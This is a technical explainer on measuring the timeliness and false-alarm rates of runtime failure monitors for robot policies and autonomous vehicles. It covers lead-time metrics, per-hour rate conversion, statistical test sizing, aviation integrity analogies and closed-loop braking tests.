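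Many monitors use simpler rules than CUSUM. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, raise an alarm only once the score has stayed above the threshold for a set number of consecutive frames. If the shuttle's monitor required five frames, the first alarm would come at least 0.4 seconds after the start of the failure, a third of the time available. Other monitors average the score over a sliding window. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) found that a longer window made its robot monitor, FIPER, more accurate but mostly slower to detect failures. It suggests that early warnings may be worth extra false alarms in robotic surgery, but not in a warehouse where a misplaced parcel is harmless and someone has to check every alarm.

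### How robot researchers measure timeliness

Much of the recent work on timing measures concerns robot arms. The monitors in these studies track a policy, which is a network that turns camera images and often a written instruction into arm movements. They predict whether the arm will fail at its task, not whether a perception output is right. The results can't be used to predict how well a monitor would do on the shuttle, but the measures could be used there.

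The simplest measure is lead time, the time from the first alarm to some later event. If the event is the collision, the shuttle needs a lead time of at least 1.3 seconds. Robot papers often measure from the onset of the failure instead, which is hard to identify when a robot fumbles, recovers and tries again. Ahmed and colleagues define the onset as the last time the robot drops the object, or the time by which a set share of successful attempts had reached a stage that the failed one never reaches, whichever is earlier. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) had an AI model estimate the onset from video frames, and they call the result approximate.

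Average lead time also depends on which failures are included. Liu and colleagues average it over the failures each monitor caught, and also report how many it caught. The table shows some of their results for two policies, OpenVLA and π0, on simulated household tasks. Lead is given as a percentage of the attempt's length, and is positive when the alarm came before the onset. The last column is calculated from the published balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm.

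| Policy | Monitor | Failures caught | Average lead, caught failures only | Successful attempts with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | SAFE-LSTM | 16% | +10.0% | 11% |
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 68% | −48.7% | 7% |
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 81% | +8.1% | 27% |
| π0 | Diff-DAgger | 99% | +12.0% | 93% |
| π0 | RND | 84% | −4.4% | 9% |
| π0 | ReAP | 78% | +4.5% | 5% |

For both policies, the monitor with the longest lead was unfit for use. SAFE-LSTM missed five out of six failures with one policy, and Diff-DAgger raised alarms on nearly every attempt with the other. Lead time is averaged only over caught failures, so a monitor's average rises when it misses a failure that it would otherwise have caught late. There is better evidence of early detection for ReAP, which checks the current image and predicts what the planned movement will lead to. But with OpenVLA, it also raised false alarms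 on about a quarter of the successful attempts.

Comparing averages can hide late alarms even if the monitor catches every failure. *FailureSpot* (2026) reports that, at its most accurate setting, its detector raises alarms before the average onset of failure. Suppose the shuttle's alarm comes after 0.2 seconds in eight episodes and after 2 seconds in two. The average is 0.56 seconds, less than half the deadline, but the two episodes with late alarms still end in a collision.

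### Combining accuracy and time in one number

Time-weighted accuracy includes the missed failures. In the balanced form that Liu and colleagues use, each failure earns 1 − t/T, where t is the time of the first alarm and T is the length of the attempt, and a missed failure earns 0:

time-weighted accuracy = ½ × (average credit per failure + share of successes without an alarm)

A monitor that never alarms scores 0.5, and so does one that always alarms on the first frame. ReAP scored highest in all four simulated settings that Liu and colleagues tested. With OpenVLA, for example, it scored 0.701 and the next best monitor scored 0.622. With π0, two of its competitors scored 0.490 and 0.454, which is worse than alarming at the start of every attempt. On a real robot, ReAP was best on two of three tasks. The alarms did not change what the robot did in any of these tests, so the results don't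 show whether a warning would have prevented the failure.

Changing how a monitor is trained can raise its time-weighted accuracy while lowering its unweighted accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained one monitor, SAFE-MLP, with two kinds of labels. The first marked every frame of a failed attempt as a failure, and the second rose gradually from 0 to 1 over the attempt. The gradual labels moved the average alarm from 93% to 64% of the attempt (counting misses as 100%) and raised the time-weighted accuracy from 0.498 to 0.622. But they lowered the balanced accuracy from 0.797 to 0.687, so a team that looked only at that score would have kept the version with the later alarms.

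In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that doesn't depend on one threshold. The penalized detection time of a failed attempt is the time of the first alarm as a fraction of the attempt's length, or 1 if the monitor misses the failure. They average this over all failed attempts, plot it against precision for every useful threshold, and take the area under the curve, called AUCPDT, where lower is better. The measure doesn't require specifying when the failure began, which they consider arbitrary when a robot may retry a failed step.

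The FAIL paper compared its monitor with several others on a large set of simulated tasks. With one policy, X-VLA, the monitor STAC separated failed attempts from successful ones almost without error (AUPRC 1.00, against 0.94 for FAIL), but it did so late, with the worst AUCPDT of all the monitors (0.31, against 0.18 for FAIL; lower is better). With another policy, π0.5, STAC was worst on both measures, and the monitor ACE had a slightly better AUCPDT than FAIL (0.43 against 0.47), though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

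An earlier alarm always improves the score on both measures, but the shuttle only needs an alarm by the deadline. Suppose one monitor first alarms on frame 12 in all ten episodes, and another alarms on frame 1 in six episodes and on frame 16 in the other four. The average penalized detection time is 0.44 for the first monitor and 0.24 for the second, so the second looks much better. But the first prevents all ten collisions, and the second prevents only six. Time-weighted accuracy also ranks the two monitors in the wrong order. AUCPDT also averages over levels of precision, so, like AUROC, it includes thresholds that a vehicle could never use.

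Neither measure includes the time the monitor takes to compute its score. Both count steps of the recorded attempt, and Seligmann and colleagues tested the competing monitors on replays because those monitors were too slow to run live. Liu and colleagues measured computing time on one graphics processor, including the policy's own 67 milliseconds for monitors that depend on the policy. ReAP's image check took 10 milliseconds and its prediction took 81, while STAC took 224 and Diff-DAgger took 776. A delay of 776 milliseconds would use about two thirds of the shuttle's 1.2 seconds. A team should therefore measure latency from when the sensor takes the reading to when the fallback receives the alarm.

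### Finding the deadline by experiment

The shuttle's deadline follows from a simple formula because the shuttle brakes in a straight line. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) studies a task for which no such formula is reliable. A robot arm carries an object on a flat tray at full speed, and the attempt fails if the object slides off. Stopping the arm too late doesn't help, because the object keeps sliding.

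The last useful moment for an alarm was found by replaying each failed attempt with an emergency stop at different times. If a stop halfway to the fall prevented it, the next replay used a later stop. If a stop at three quarters was then too late, the next replay used a time between the two. The search ended when a stop at one time step prevented the fall and a stop at the next did not. On the real robot, people had to reset the scene and repeat the movement for each replay, so most of the data come from simulation (5,775 simulated attempts and 254 real ones).

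They then scored their monitor, also called PREFAIL, against this deadline. An alarm on a real failure counts as a true positive only if it comes in time, and otherwise as a false positive. On the real robot, one version reached a precision of 94.4% and a recall of 98.5%. The competing monitors, which look for unfamiliar situations, raised an alarm on every attempt, and in simulation their precision was at most 39%.

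Recall can overstate how often alarms come in time, because a late alarm is scored as a false positive, which lowers precision but not recall. For the shuttle's passengers, a late alarm and a missing one both mean a collision. On the real robot, PREFAIL's share of timely detections would be about 93% if all its false positives were late alarms and 98.5% if none were.

Shangguan and colleagues also report how much of the time before the deadline had passed when the alarm came:

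timeliness ratio = time of the alarm / latest useful time

The best value of this ratio is 1, so it favors later alarms, whereas time-weighted accuracy and AUCPDT favor earlier ones. It suits a factory, where every early stop wastes working time. For the shuttle, an alarm on frame 2 would score 0.08 and one on frame 13 would score 1, although both prevent the collision and the later one leaves no margin for a wet road. A team would do better to report the timely detection share and, separately, how much margin the timely alarms leave.

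Replaying also works for vehicles, at least in simulation. With 25 frames, a binary search finds the last useful frame in about five runs per episode. The search assumes that if stopping at one frame prevents the harm, stopping at any earlier frame does too. This holds for the shuttle on an empty street, but not if stopping earlier would leave it standing across a tram line.

The deadline also depends on the fallback, because a gradual slowdown needs an earlier warning than an emergency stop. A team that changes the fallback therefore has to find the deadlines again. In one real attempt that Shangguan and colleagues describe, the object fell after about 0.86 seconds at full speed. When the arm slowed down gradually as the predicted risk rose, it finished the task in 1.3 seconds without dropping the object, 0.1 seconds later than planned. *RESCUE*, the study of robot monitors mentioned earlier,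 uses a related limit called the recoverability horizon.

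## From frames to false alarms and missed hazards per hour or mile

The shuttle's passengers notice stops and collisions, not frames. To compare monitors in those terms, a team has to convert frame-by-frame results into rates, which takes three steps:

1. Join each run of consecutive alarmed frames into one alarm event.
2. Match the alarm events to the hazard episodes. An event inside a set time window around an episode is a correct alarm, and any other event is a false alarm. An episode with no event in its window is a missed hazard.
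3. Divide the false alarms and the missed hazards by the hours or miles driven.

At an FPR of 1%, the shuttle's monitor alarms on 360 good frames an hour. If these come in runs of 12, the monitor raises 30 false alarms an hour, or one every two minutes. At 22.4 mph, that is 1.3 per mile. In general,

false alarms per hour = frames per hour × FPR / frames per run

The same formula gives the FPR needed to meet a target. For one false alarm per 100 hours, the FPR must be 0.01 × 12 / 36,000, or about 3.3 in a million. That is 3,000 times lower than the monitor's actual FPR.

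This target is correct only if the runs stay 12 frames long. Raising the threshold usually shortens them, because only the highest scores in each run still exceed it. With runs of three frames, an FPR of 3.3 in a million means one false alarm every 25 hours instead of every 100. A team should therefore count events at the threshold it intends to use rather than scale them from the FPR.

### How the joining rule and the window change the count

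Suppose the monitor's score dips below the threshold for two frames in the middle of each false alarm. A rule that joins only consecutive frames then counts 60 false alarms an hour instead of 30, though the passengers would feel no difference. Ignoring gaps of up to half a second brings the count back to 30. Ignoring gaps of up to 30 seconds merges some separate alarms, and the count falls to about 23 if the false alarms come at random times.

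The best choice of gap depends on the fallback. If the shuttle waits 30 seconds after each stop, a second alarm during the wait doesn't cause another stop, so a 30-second gap gives the most realistic count. If the shuttle drives on as soon as the alarm ends, a second alarm can cause another jolt even if it comes shortly after the first.

Joining also hides how long alarms last. A monitor that alarms continuously for 100 hours has only one alarm event, which looks like an excellent rate. The team should also report the share of time spent in alarm, which for the shuttle's monitor is 1%, or 36 seconds an hour.

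The matching window affects both missed hazards and false alarms. For the shuttle, it should close 1.2 seconds after the failure starts, which is the last moment an alarm is useful. If it stays open until the collision at 2.5 seconds, a monitor that always alarms too late gets credit for every episode.

Opening the window too early credits the monitor for coincidental alarms. Suppose the 30 alarms an hour are unrelated to perception failures. If the window opens when the failure starts, about 2% of episodes contain an alarm by chance. If it opens a minute earlier, about 41% do.

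Matching is harder when the fallback is active, because braking changes what happens next. If the shuttle stops and nobody gets hurt, the alarm may have prevented a collision or may have been pointless. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) stresses that validating automatic emergency braking requires accurately distinguishing necessary interventions from pointless ones. *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations* (Gong and Wang, 2026) applies fixed criteria to logs from city buses and checks the results against time to collision, the time until impact if nobody changes speed or direction. The shuttle's team could also record alarms without connecting them to the brakes, and watch what happens.

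### Hours, miles or encounters

Hours are a natural denominator for false alarms that depend on time rather than distance, such as those from a raindrop on the lens. But a team can lower its hourly rate by including time when the shuttle stands at a stop with little in view. A per-mile rate avoids this problem and matches how traffic statistics usually count crashes. It doubles, though, when a shuttle slows from 10 to 5 m/s in heavy traffic, even if the hourly rate stays at 30.

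The rate of missed hazards, whether per hour or per mile, depends on the route as well as the monitor. Suppose the monitor's alarm comes in time in 80% of hazard episodes. If the shuttle meets one episode per 100 hours, it has one missed hazard per 500 hours. On a route with five times as many episodes, it has one per 100 hours with the same monitor. It is better to report both the episodes per hour and the share missed, because the share describes the monitor's performance and multiplying the two gives the risk to passengers. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) also treats a drive as a sequence of encounters with obstacles, and sets its safety target as expected collisions per distance.

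Simulation studies often report results per trial. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested an emergency-braking monitor on simulated road users crossing the vehicle's path. The monitor ordered braking in 76% of the avoidable collisions and in 1.1% of the trials where no braking was needed. If the shuttle met 20 harmless crossings of this kind an hour, a 1.1% false-alarm rate would cause a needless stop about once every 4.5 hours. With two crossings an hour, it would cause one about every 45 hours.

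Per-scenario results are just as hard to interpret without the scenarios' duration. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a perception monitor raised false alarms in five of 76 scenarios that ended without a collision. That would be 12 false alarms an hour if each scenario lasted 20 seconds, and four if each lasted a minute.

### RiskMonitor on recorded driving

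*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* is one of the few monitoring studies to count whole events. Its system, RiskMonitor, monitors an end-to-end planner, a network that turns sensor data directly into a path for the car. Just before producing its paths, the planner represents its own plan and each detected road user as a list of numbers called a token. RiskMonitor uses these tokens to estimate the chance that the plan leads to a collision within three seconds. A stronger version, RiskMonitor-G, also uses the distances between the planned path and other road users' predicted paths.

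RiskMonitor therefore evaluates the plan rather than perception alone. Perception failures still matter, because 11–21% of the planned collisions, depending on the planner, involved an object that the planner had not detected. With the UniAD planner and a frame FPR of 10%, RiskMonitor-G caught only 18% of the collisions with undetected objects, compared with 79% of those with detected objects. With two of the other three planners, it caught both kinds of collision about equally often.

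The test used 50 minutes of driving from nuScenes, in 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, with two labeled frames per second. A frame counted as a collision if the planned path came within a metre of where another road user actually went. Consecutive collision frames formed one episode. The study counted an episode as detected if an alarm came during it or in the three seconds before it. An alarm event was false if no collision frame occurred during it or in the three seconds after it. The table shows the results for RiskMonitor-G.

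| Planner | AUROC | Episodes detected at one false alarm every 2 minutes | Every minute | Every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.903 | 53% | 69% | 84% |
| VAD | 0.907 | 34% | 46% | 71% |
| GenAD | 0.903 | 48% | 69% | 77% |
| SparseDrive | 0.908 | 54% | 58% | 73% |

At the shuttle's rate of 30 false alarms an hour, or one every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G detected 33.6–54.0% of the episodes. Detecting 70.9–83.9% required one false alarm every 30 seconds.

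AUROC gives little indication of these results. It is almost the same for all four planners, yet at the lowest false-alarm rate, the share of episodes the monitor detected was about 20 percentage points lower with VAD than with SparseDrive. The planners make different mistakes, so this comparison reflects both the monitor's ability and the difficulty of the episodes.

The study also allows a cleaner comparison on the same planner. It tested a simple rule that raises an alarm if the planned path overlaps the planner's own predictions of where others will go. With VAD, the rule had an AUROC of only 0.716, but at one false alarm a minute it detected exactly as many episodes as RiskMonitor-G. The rule scores most frames zero, which lowers its AUROC, but the few frames it flags are mostly real collisions. At two false alarms a minute, the rule had no useful scores left and detected 48% of episodes,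 against 71% for RiskMonitor-G.

The detection figures are probably too high. The window opens three seconds before the episode and lasts until it ends, so it includes alarms that come too late to act on. For a two-second episode, if alarms came at random twice a minute, at least one would fall inside the window about 15% of the time. The study also set each threshold on the same 50 minutes that it used for scoring, so the false-alarm rate on new drives could be quite different.

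Collision episodes were also far more common than on a real road. The planners entered a new one every 26 to 45 seconds, because the label includes near misses and nobody corrected the plans. When hazards are that frequent, a fair share of alarms can be correct even with 30 false alarms an hour. At the shuttle's rate of one hazard per 100 hours, there would be 3,000 false alarms for each hazard.

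The paper warns that 50 minutes of driving is too short to measure a rate relevant to deployment, such as one false alarm an hour. Its closed-loop braking test, covered in the next section, cannot measure such a rate either, because every scenario in it is dangerous.

### How much driving a rate requires

If events occur independently and at a constant rate r, the number of events in T hours follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of seeing none is

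probability of no events = e^(−r × T)

A monitor that averages one false alarm an hour has a 43% chance of raising none in 50 minutes. At 3.6 an hour, the chance is still 5%. Fifty minutes without a false alarm therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 3.6 an hour.

Setting the probability to 5% and solving for T gives the rule of three:

hours needed without an event = 3 / highest acceptable rate

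Showing that the rate is no higher than one missed hazard per 10,000 hours therefore takes 30,000 hours without a miss. One shuttle running ten hours a day would need more than eight years, and a fleet of 100 would need a month. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) suggests that automated vehicles should go 1 million to 10 million hours between collisions, which is 10 to 100 times its figure for the time between severe accidents with human drivers. Confirming even the lower target would take 3 million hours of driving without a collision.

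Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule from the safety standard ISO 21448 in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. They point out that a team can't simply extend the test after an event, because extra chances to pass would let too many bad systems through. The team has to decide beforehand how many events it will tolerate. Tolerating more events requires a longer test but gives a good monitor a better chance of passing.

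| Misses allowed | Hours needed for a limit of one per 10,000 hours | Chance of passing if the true rate is one per 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% |

A monitor that is twice as good as required would therefore fail the shortest test nearly four times out of five.

When a test does produce events, the Poisson distribution gives a range for the true rate. Three false alarms in 100 hours are consistent with a true rate of 0.6 to 8.8 per 100 hours, at 95% confidence. Percentages based on few trials are also uncertain. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* reports needless braking in four of 18 trials in a second set of simulations, and calls this a thin sample. The true share could be anywhere from 6% to 48%. The crossing trials had 799 needless stops in 71,497 runs,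 so the range is only 1.0% to 1.2%.

These ranges are too narrow if events cluster. Ten false alarms during one rainstorm provide little evidence about how the monitor will behave in the next. The RiskMonitor study accounts for clustering by resampling whole scenes instead of frames, which gives a range of 24% to 43% for its VAD figure of 34%. The shuttle's team could resample whole days.

### Replacing driving hours with staged encounters

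The shuttle meets one hazard per 100 hours, so a limit of one missed hazard per 10,000 hours means missing no more than 1% of hazard episodes. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes about 300 episodes without a miss, which is again 30,000 hours. A team can stage 300 encounters much faster on a test track or in simulation.

Betschinske and colleagues describe how to combine such a test with road driving:

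rate of missed hazards = rate of hazard episodes × share missed

The team estimates the hazard rate and the share of hazards missed separately. To keep 95% confidence overall, it can allow a 2.5% risk of error in each estimate. Suppose it drives 1,000 hours with a safety driver and records ten hazard episodes. The upper limit on the hazard rate is then 1.84 episodes per 100 hours, so the share missed has to be below 0.54% to meet the target. Showing this takes about 680 staged encounters without a miss. The team therefore needs 1,000 hours on the road plus the staged tests, instead of 30,000 hours on the road.

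The saving depends on the staged encounters being as hard for the monitor as real ones. Staging only pedestrians in daylight doesn't show how well the monitor handles cyclists at dusk. Reusing recordings from an older vehicle raises a similar doubt, and Betschinske and colleagues see no settled way to show that such recordings are still valid.

Staged tests also rarely contain situations in their real proportions, so the team has to reweight the results:

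share missed on the road = sum over situations of (share of real episodes × share missed in tests)

Suppose the team stages 100 encounters in dry weather and 100 in rain, and the monitor misses 2 of the dry ones and 20 of the rainy ones. The raw share missed is 11%. If one in ten real episodes happens in rain, the reweighted share is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. If two in ten happen in rain, it is 5.6%.

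Reweighting assumes that the list of situations is complete, that the weights are right and that the tests within each situation resemble real driving. A situation missing from the list counts as if it never occurred. Rare situations also tend to have few tests, which makes their results uncertain. *The missing link (2021)* measured how often a perception system missed a car ahead in 1,479 ordinary frames and 67 crowded ones. The system missed the car in 5.2% of the ordinary frames and 4.5% of the crowded ones. But at 99% confidence, the upper limit on the miss rate was 6.7% for ordinary frames and 11.0% for crowded ones.

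Oboril and colleagues estimate the collision rate by reweighting perception errors. For each road type and speed range, they multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where an error would cause a collision, then add up the products. This assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent within each group. Rain can violate the assumption because it affects both. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, and rain makes errors five times and dangerous situations three times as common. Multiplying the overall averages then underestimates the collision rate by 30%. Treating rain as a separate group, which their model allows, removes this underestimate.

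### How satellite navigation specifies its monitors

Aviation has long set rates for similar monitors. The US Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), in service since 2003 according to the *WAAS Performance Standard*, corrects GPS signals for aircraft and warns pilots when they can't rely on the position. The international rules for such systems, as published by Fiji's aviation authority (CAAF) in *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Volume I* (2026), cover accuracy, integrity, continuity and availability. Integrity corresponds to missed hazards, and continuity to needless stops.

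Integrity risk is the chance that the estimated position is dangerously wrong and no alert comes in time. WAAS gives each aircraft an upper bound on its position error. According to *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (Walter, Enge and DeCleene, 2012), this bound must fail in fewer than one in 10 million landing approaches. For GPS itself, the Philippine version of the international rules, *M.C. for Am. to CAR ANS Part 6* (2019), sets a maximum probability of 1 in 100,000 per hour that a satellite's signal has a large error and no alert comes within 10 seconds.

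The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the start of such an error and the warning. Inside GNSS's *FAA Publishes WAAS Performance Standard, LPV Approach Procedures* gives 6.2 seconds for approaches in which WAAS also guides the descent.

Continuity risk is the chance of losing the service unexpectedly during an operation, whether or not the alarm was justified. The Philippine rules limit the chance of an unscheduled loss of a GPS satellite's signal from its place in the constellation to 2 in 10,000 per hour. Another amendment to the same rules, CAAP's *Amendment to CAR ANS Part 6* (2023), expresses continuity risk for landing approaches per 15 seconds.

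Availability is the share of time the service is good enough to use. The FAA's *WAAS PAN Report 95* counts the most demanding WAAS approach service as available only when the calculated error bounds are below 40 metres horizontally and 35 metres vertically.

The table applies the first three terms to the shuttle, assuming as before that the alarm comes in time in 80% of hazard episodes.

| Aviation term | Counterpart for the shuttle | Shuttle's value |
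|---|---|---|
| Integrity risk | hazard episode without a timely alarm | 2 in 1,000 per hour |
| Time to alert | longest useful detection latency | 1.2 seconds |
| Continuity risk | unplanned stop | 12% in any 15 seconds |

A specification in this form prevents a team from improving one figure by letting another get worse unnoticed. Raising alarms more often reduces integrity risk but increases continuity risk, and waiting for more evidence does the reverse.

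Walter and colleagues explain that aviation's integrity requirement applies to each individual approach and all users, because satellites move and atmospheric conditions change. The continuity requirement for landing approaches is an average over time. For the shuttle, such an average could hide a serious problem. If it had one false alarm per 100 hours over a year, but all of them fell in the 1% of hours with snow, passengers would experience an average of one an hour when it snowed.

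Aviation cannot demonstrate its integrity figure by counting failures alone, since the rule of three would require 30 million approaches without one. The claim has to rest largely on analyzing how errors arise, which is easier for satellite signals than for a camera. Ground stations at known positions can continuously measure the error in the signals, but the shuttle has no independent record of where every pedestrian is.

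### Rate requirements for driving

Regulations for emergency braking don't always specify a maximum false-alarm rate. A draft Indian standard from the Automotive Industry Standards Committee, which draws on UN Regulation 152, only requires that false warnings and false braking not be so common that they encourage drivers to switch the system off.

ISO 21448 contains an example that leads to a number. As Betschinske and colleagues describe it, unintended braking should be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Dividing the total distance driven in a country by the number of such collisions gives the minimum distance between false stops. This is strict, because most false stops don't lead to a collision. The standard therefore also allows a looser limit:

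acceptable rate of false stops = acceptable rate of harm / probability that a false stop causes harm

Suppose the shuttle's operator accepts one rear-end collision per 100,000 hours. If a vehicle follows closely during 10% of false stops, and its driver fails to brake in time in 5% of those cases, one false stop in 200 causes a collision. To stay within the operator's limit, the shuttle can make at most one false stop per 500 hours. Its rate of 30 per hour is 15,000 times that. Checking the false-stop limit takes 1,500 hours without a false stop, while checking the collision limit directly takes 300,000 hours without a collision.

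The probability of harm also depends on how long the false alarm lasts. In a study of German motorway traffic, Oboril and colleagues found that a false alarm had to cause hard braking for more than a second to have noticeable consequences. Many one-frame alarms may therefore be harmless on motorways, while the shuttle's 1.2-second false alarms are just long enough to matter. A standing bus passenger could fall after a shorter period of braking.

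*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe (2022)*, a safety case for a system that brakes for pedestrians, limits the detector itself to 0.1% false positives per image. The detector processes at least ten images a second, as the shuttle does, and at ten the limit allows 36 false detections an hour. These would make three events an hour if they came in runs of 12 frames, or 36 if each were isolated. Needless stops would be fewer, because not every false detection is in the vehicle's path, but a detector could meet this limit and still cause far more than one needless stop per 100 hours.

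For misses, the same safety case uses short sequences instead of single images. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres more than once. This partly accounts for the greater danger of repeated misses. But if a pedestrian were always in view, the remaining 1% would still allow 72 half-second sequences an hour in which the detector misses someone at least twice.

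## Closed-loop tests with the fallback running

Staged encounters can measure the share of hazards a monitor misses. If the team also connects the alarm to the brakes, the encounters show whether the shuttle stops in time, whether the stop causes a different accident, and how often the shuttle stops unnecessarily.

### Three runs of each scenario

To credit the monitor with preventing a collision, the team has to know what would have happened without it. In simulation, the team can find out by running each scenario with the monitor off, with it on, and with perfect perception, meaning that the planner gets the true positions of all objects and no monitor runs. Safety gain and residual hazard are comparisons between these three cases.

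All three runs use the same random seed, the number that determines the weather, the sensor noise and the timing of other road users. The runs with the monitor on and off are then identical until the first alarm, and every later difference comes from the fallback. The team should confirm this by running the monitor-off version twice, because some simulators give different results even with the same seed. Each road user also needs its own stream of random numbers, so that early braking by the fallback can't change the numbers a cyclist two streets away receives.

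The table shows invented results for the shuttle in 400 scenarios. In 100 of them, it has a collision if the monitor is off.

| Monitor off | Monitor on | Outcome | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| collision | no collision | harm prevented | 80 |
| collision | collision | harm remaining | 20 |
| no collision | collision | harm newly caused | 6 |
| no collision | stops, no collision | needless intervention | 54 |
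| no collision | no stop, no collision | no effect | 240 |

If a report gives only totals, readers will see that collisions fell from 100 to 26, but not that six of the 26 are new, such as a car running into the back of the shuttle after a needless stop.

The runs with perfect perception help explain the 20 remaining collisions. If five also happen with perfect perception, the cause is probably either the planner or a pedestrian who stepped out too close for any vehicle to stop. The other 15 are perception failures that the monitor missed or caught too late. The team should also record impact speeds, because an alarm that comes just after the deadline still slows the shuttle considerably before impact.

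Published tests often report less than this. In *Online Collision Risk Estimation via Monocular Depth-Aware Object Detectors and Fuzzy Inference*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a monitor that compares an object detector's output with objects it finds in a depth map, an estimate of how far away each pixel is. In a simulated car park, a high risk score made the car slow down. In one scenario, the car stopped for a cow that the detector had missed, but hit it when run without the monitor. The researchers report that the car avoided more than 80% of collisions, but not how many runs they made or how often the car braked unnecessarily.

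The monitor looked much weaker in their open-loop results. On ordinary scenes from recorded drives, the depth map revealed only 382 of the 1,279 objects that the detector had missed, or 30%. But a car approaching an obstacle gets several chances to notice it. If each frame gave an independent 30% chance, five frames would give an 83% chance. Neighboring frames are not independent, so this calculation is too optimistic, but it shows how a monitor that reveals a low share of missed objects per frame can still help avoid a high share of collisions.

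### Two baselines and a fair comparison

An always-fallback baseline triggers the fallback at the start of every scenario, which shows how much harm the fallback could prevent if the alarm always came as early as possible. If braking from the start still leaves 10 of the shuttle's 100 collisions, a better monitor probably can't prevent those 10, and the team needs a different fallback, such as steering around the obstacle. If always braking gets the best result of all, the scenario set has too few cases in which braking does harm.

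A random-alarm baseline triggers the fallback as often as the monitor does, but at times unrelated to the scene. Suppose the monitor stops the shuttle in 150 of the 400 scenarios. Random alarms would stop it in 37.5% of the dangerous ones. If half of those alarms come before the deadline and the brakes stay on, they prevent about 19 of the 100 collisions. Only the collisions the monitor prevents beyond those 19 are evidence that it recognizes perception failures. Copying the alarm times from one scenario into another is one way to generate realistic random alarms, because it keeps their number and length.

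Pairing matters most when a team compares two good monitors. Suppose a second monitor leaves 18 collisions in the 400 scenarios instead of 26. That gap of eight could easily be luck if the monitors ran in different scenarios. The result is much clearer if they ran in the same ones and the second monitor prevented every collision the first did, plus eight more. If two equally good monitors had different outcomes in eight scenarios, all eight would favor the same monitor only once in 128 tests on average.

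### Why replaying recordings is not enough

In a replay, every frame comes from the recorded vehicle's position. Suppose a perception error turns the shuttle one degree away from its lane. If nothing corrects the error, the shuttle is 17 centimetres off course after 10 metres and 87 centimetres off after 50. In a replay, though, the next frame puts the shuttle back in the middle of the lane, so the test records many small errors and no accident. It also never tests the monitor on the view from the edge of the lane, where both the detector and the monitor may do worse.

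The fallback also changes the monitor's input. Hard braking tilts the camera towards the road, and this view may trigger another alarm in a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images. One false alarm could then keep the shuttle braking until it stops, whereas the same false alarm would last a single frame on a recording made at constant speed.

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) measured how much open-loop tests miss, using three public networks that steer a car directly from camera images. The offline (open-loop) tests compared each predicted steering angle with the correct one. In the online (closed-loop) tests, the networks steered a simulated car, and the researchers looked for safety violations. The study covered more than 700 scenarios and took about 350 hours of simulation.

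Many violations in the closed-loop tests did not show up as large errors in the open-loop tests, because errors could not accumulate there. But every large open-loop error led to a severe violation in closed loop. An open-loop test can therefore rule out a bad network with little effort, but a good result does not show that a network is safe.

Ul Haq and colleagues also tried to save simulation time by finding conditions, such as certain roads or weather, under which open-loop and closed-loop tests reliably agree. No condition they found predicted agreement with a probability above 71%, so they concluded that a team can't use open-loop results to decide which simulations to skip. Their networks steer a car, so the figures don't apply to monitors, but errors also accumulate in closed-loop tests of monitors because the accumulation comes from the vehicle's movement.

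### RiskMonitor's braking test

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* connected RiskMonitor to the brakes in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates realistic camera images from recorded drives and adds a road user on a collision course. The planner was UniAD. At the first alarm, the car braked to a standstill at up to 6 m/s² and stayed stopped until the run ended. The test had 20 scenarios with 50 runs each and used the same seeds with and without a monitor.

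The table compares RiskMonitor-T, the basic version, with RiskMonitor-G and the simple overlap rule from the last section. The AUROCs come from a separate set of runs in the same simulator.

| | No monitor | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | – | 0.776 | 0.872 | 0.798 |
| Collisions, stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 6.0% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Collisions, road user from the side | 70.0% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |
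| Collisions, oncoming road user | 85.2% | 43.6% | 55.6% | 81.6% |
| Average of the three types | 63.9% | 26.5% | 23.7% | 33.3% |

All three monitors prevented many collisions, but AUROC was a poor predictor of how many. RiskMonitor-G's AUROC was almost ten points higher than RiskMonitor-T's, yet its average collision rate was only 2.8 points lower, and it did worse against oncoming road users. The overlap rule had a slightly higher AUROC than RiskMonitor-T but prevented fewer collisions, mainly because it hardly helped in the oncoming scenarios.

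These comparisons are less certain than they would be with 1,000 independent runs, because the scenarios come from only 14 recorded scenes and the 50 runs of one scenario are variations on a single situation. When the RiskMonitor study resampled whole scenes, the 95% range for RiskMonitor-T's AUROC was 0.625 to 0.877, which includes the values of both other monitors. The study gives no such ranges for the collision rates. The large drop from 63.9% is convincing, but the gap between 26.5% and 23.7% could be due to chance.

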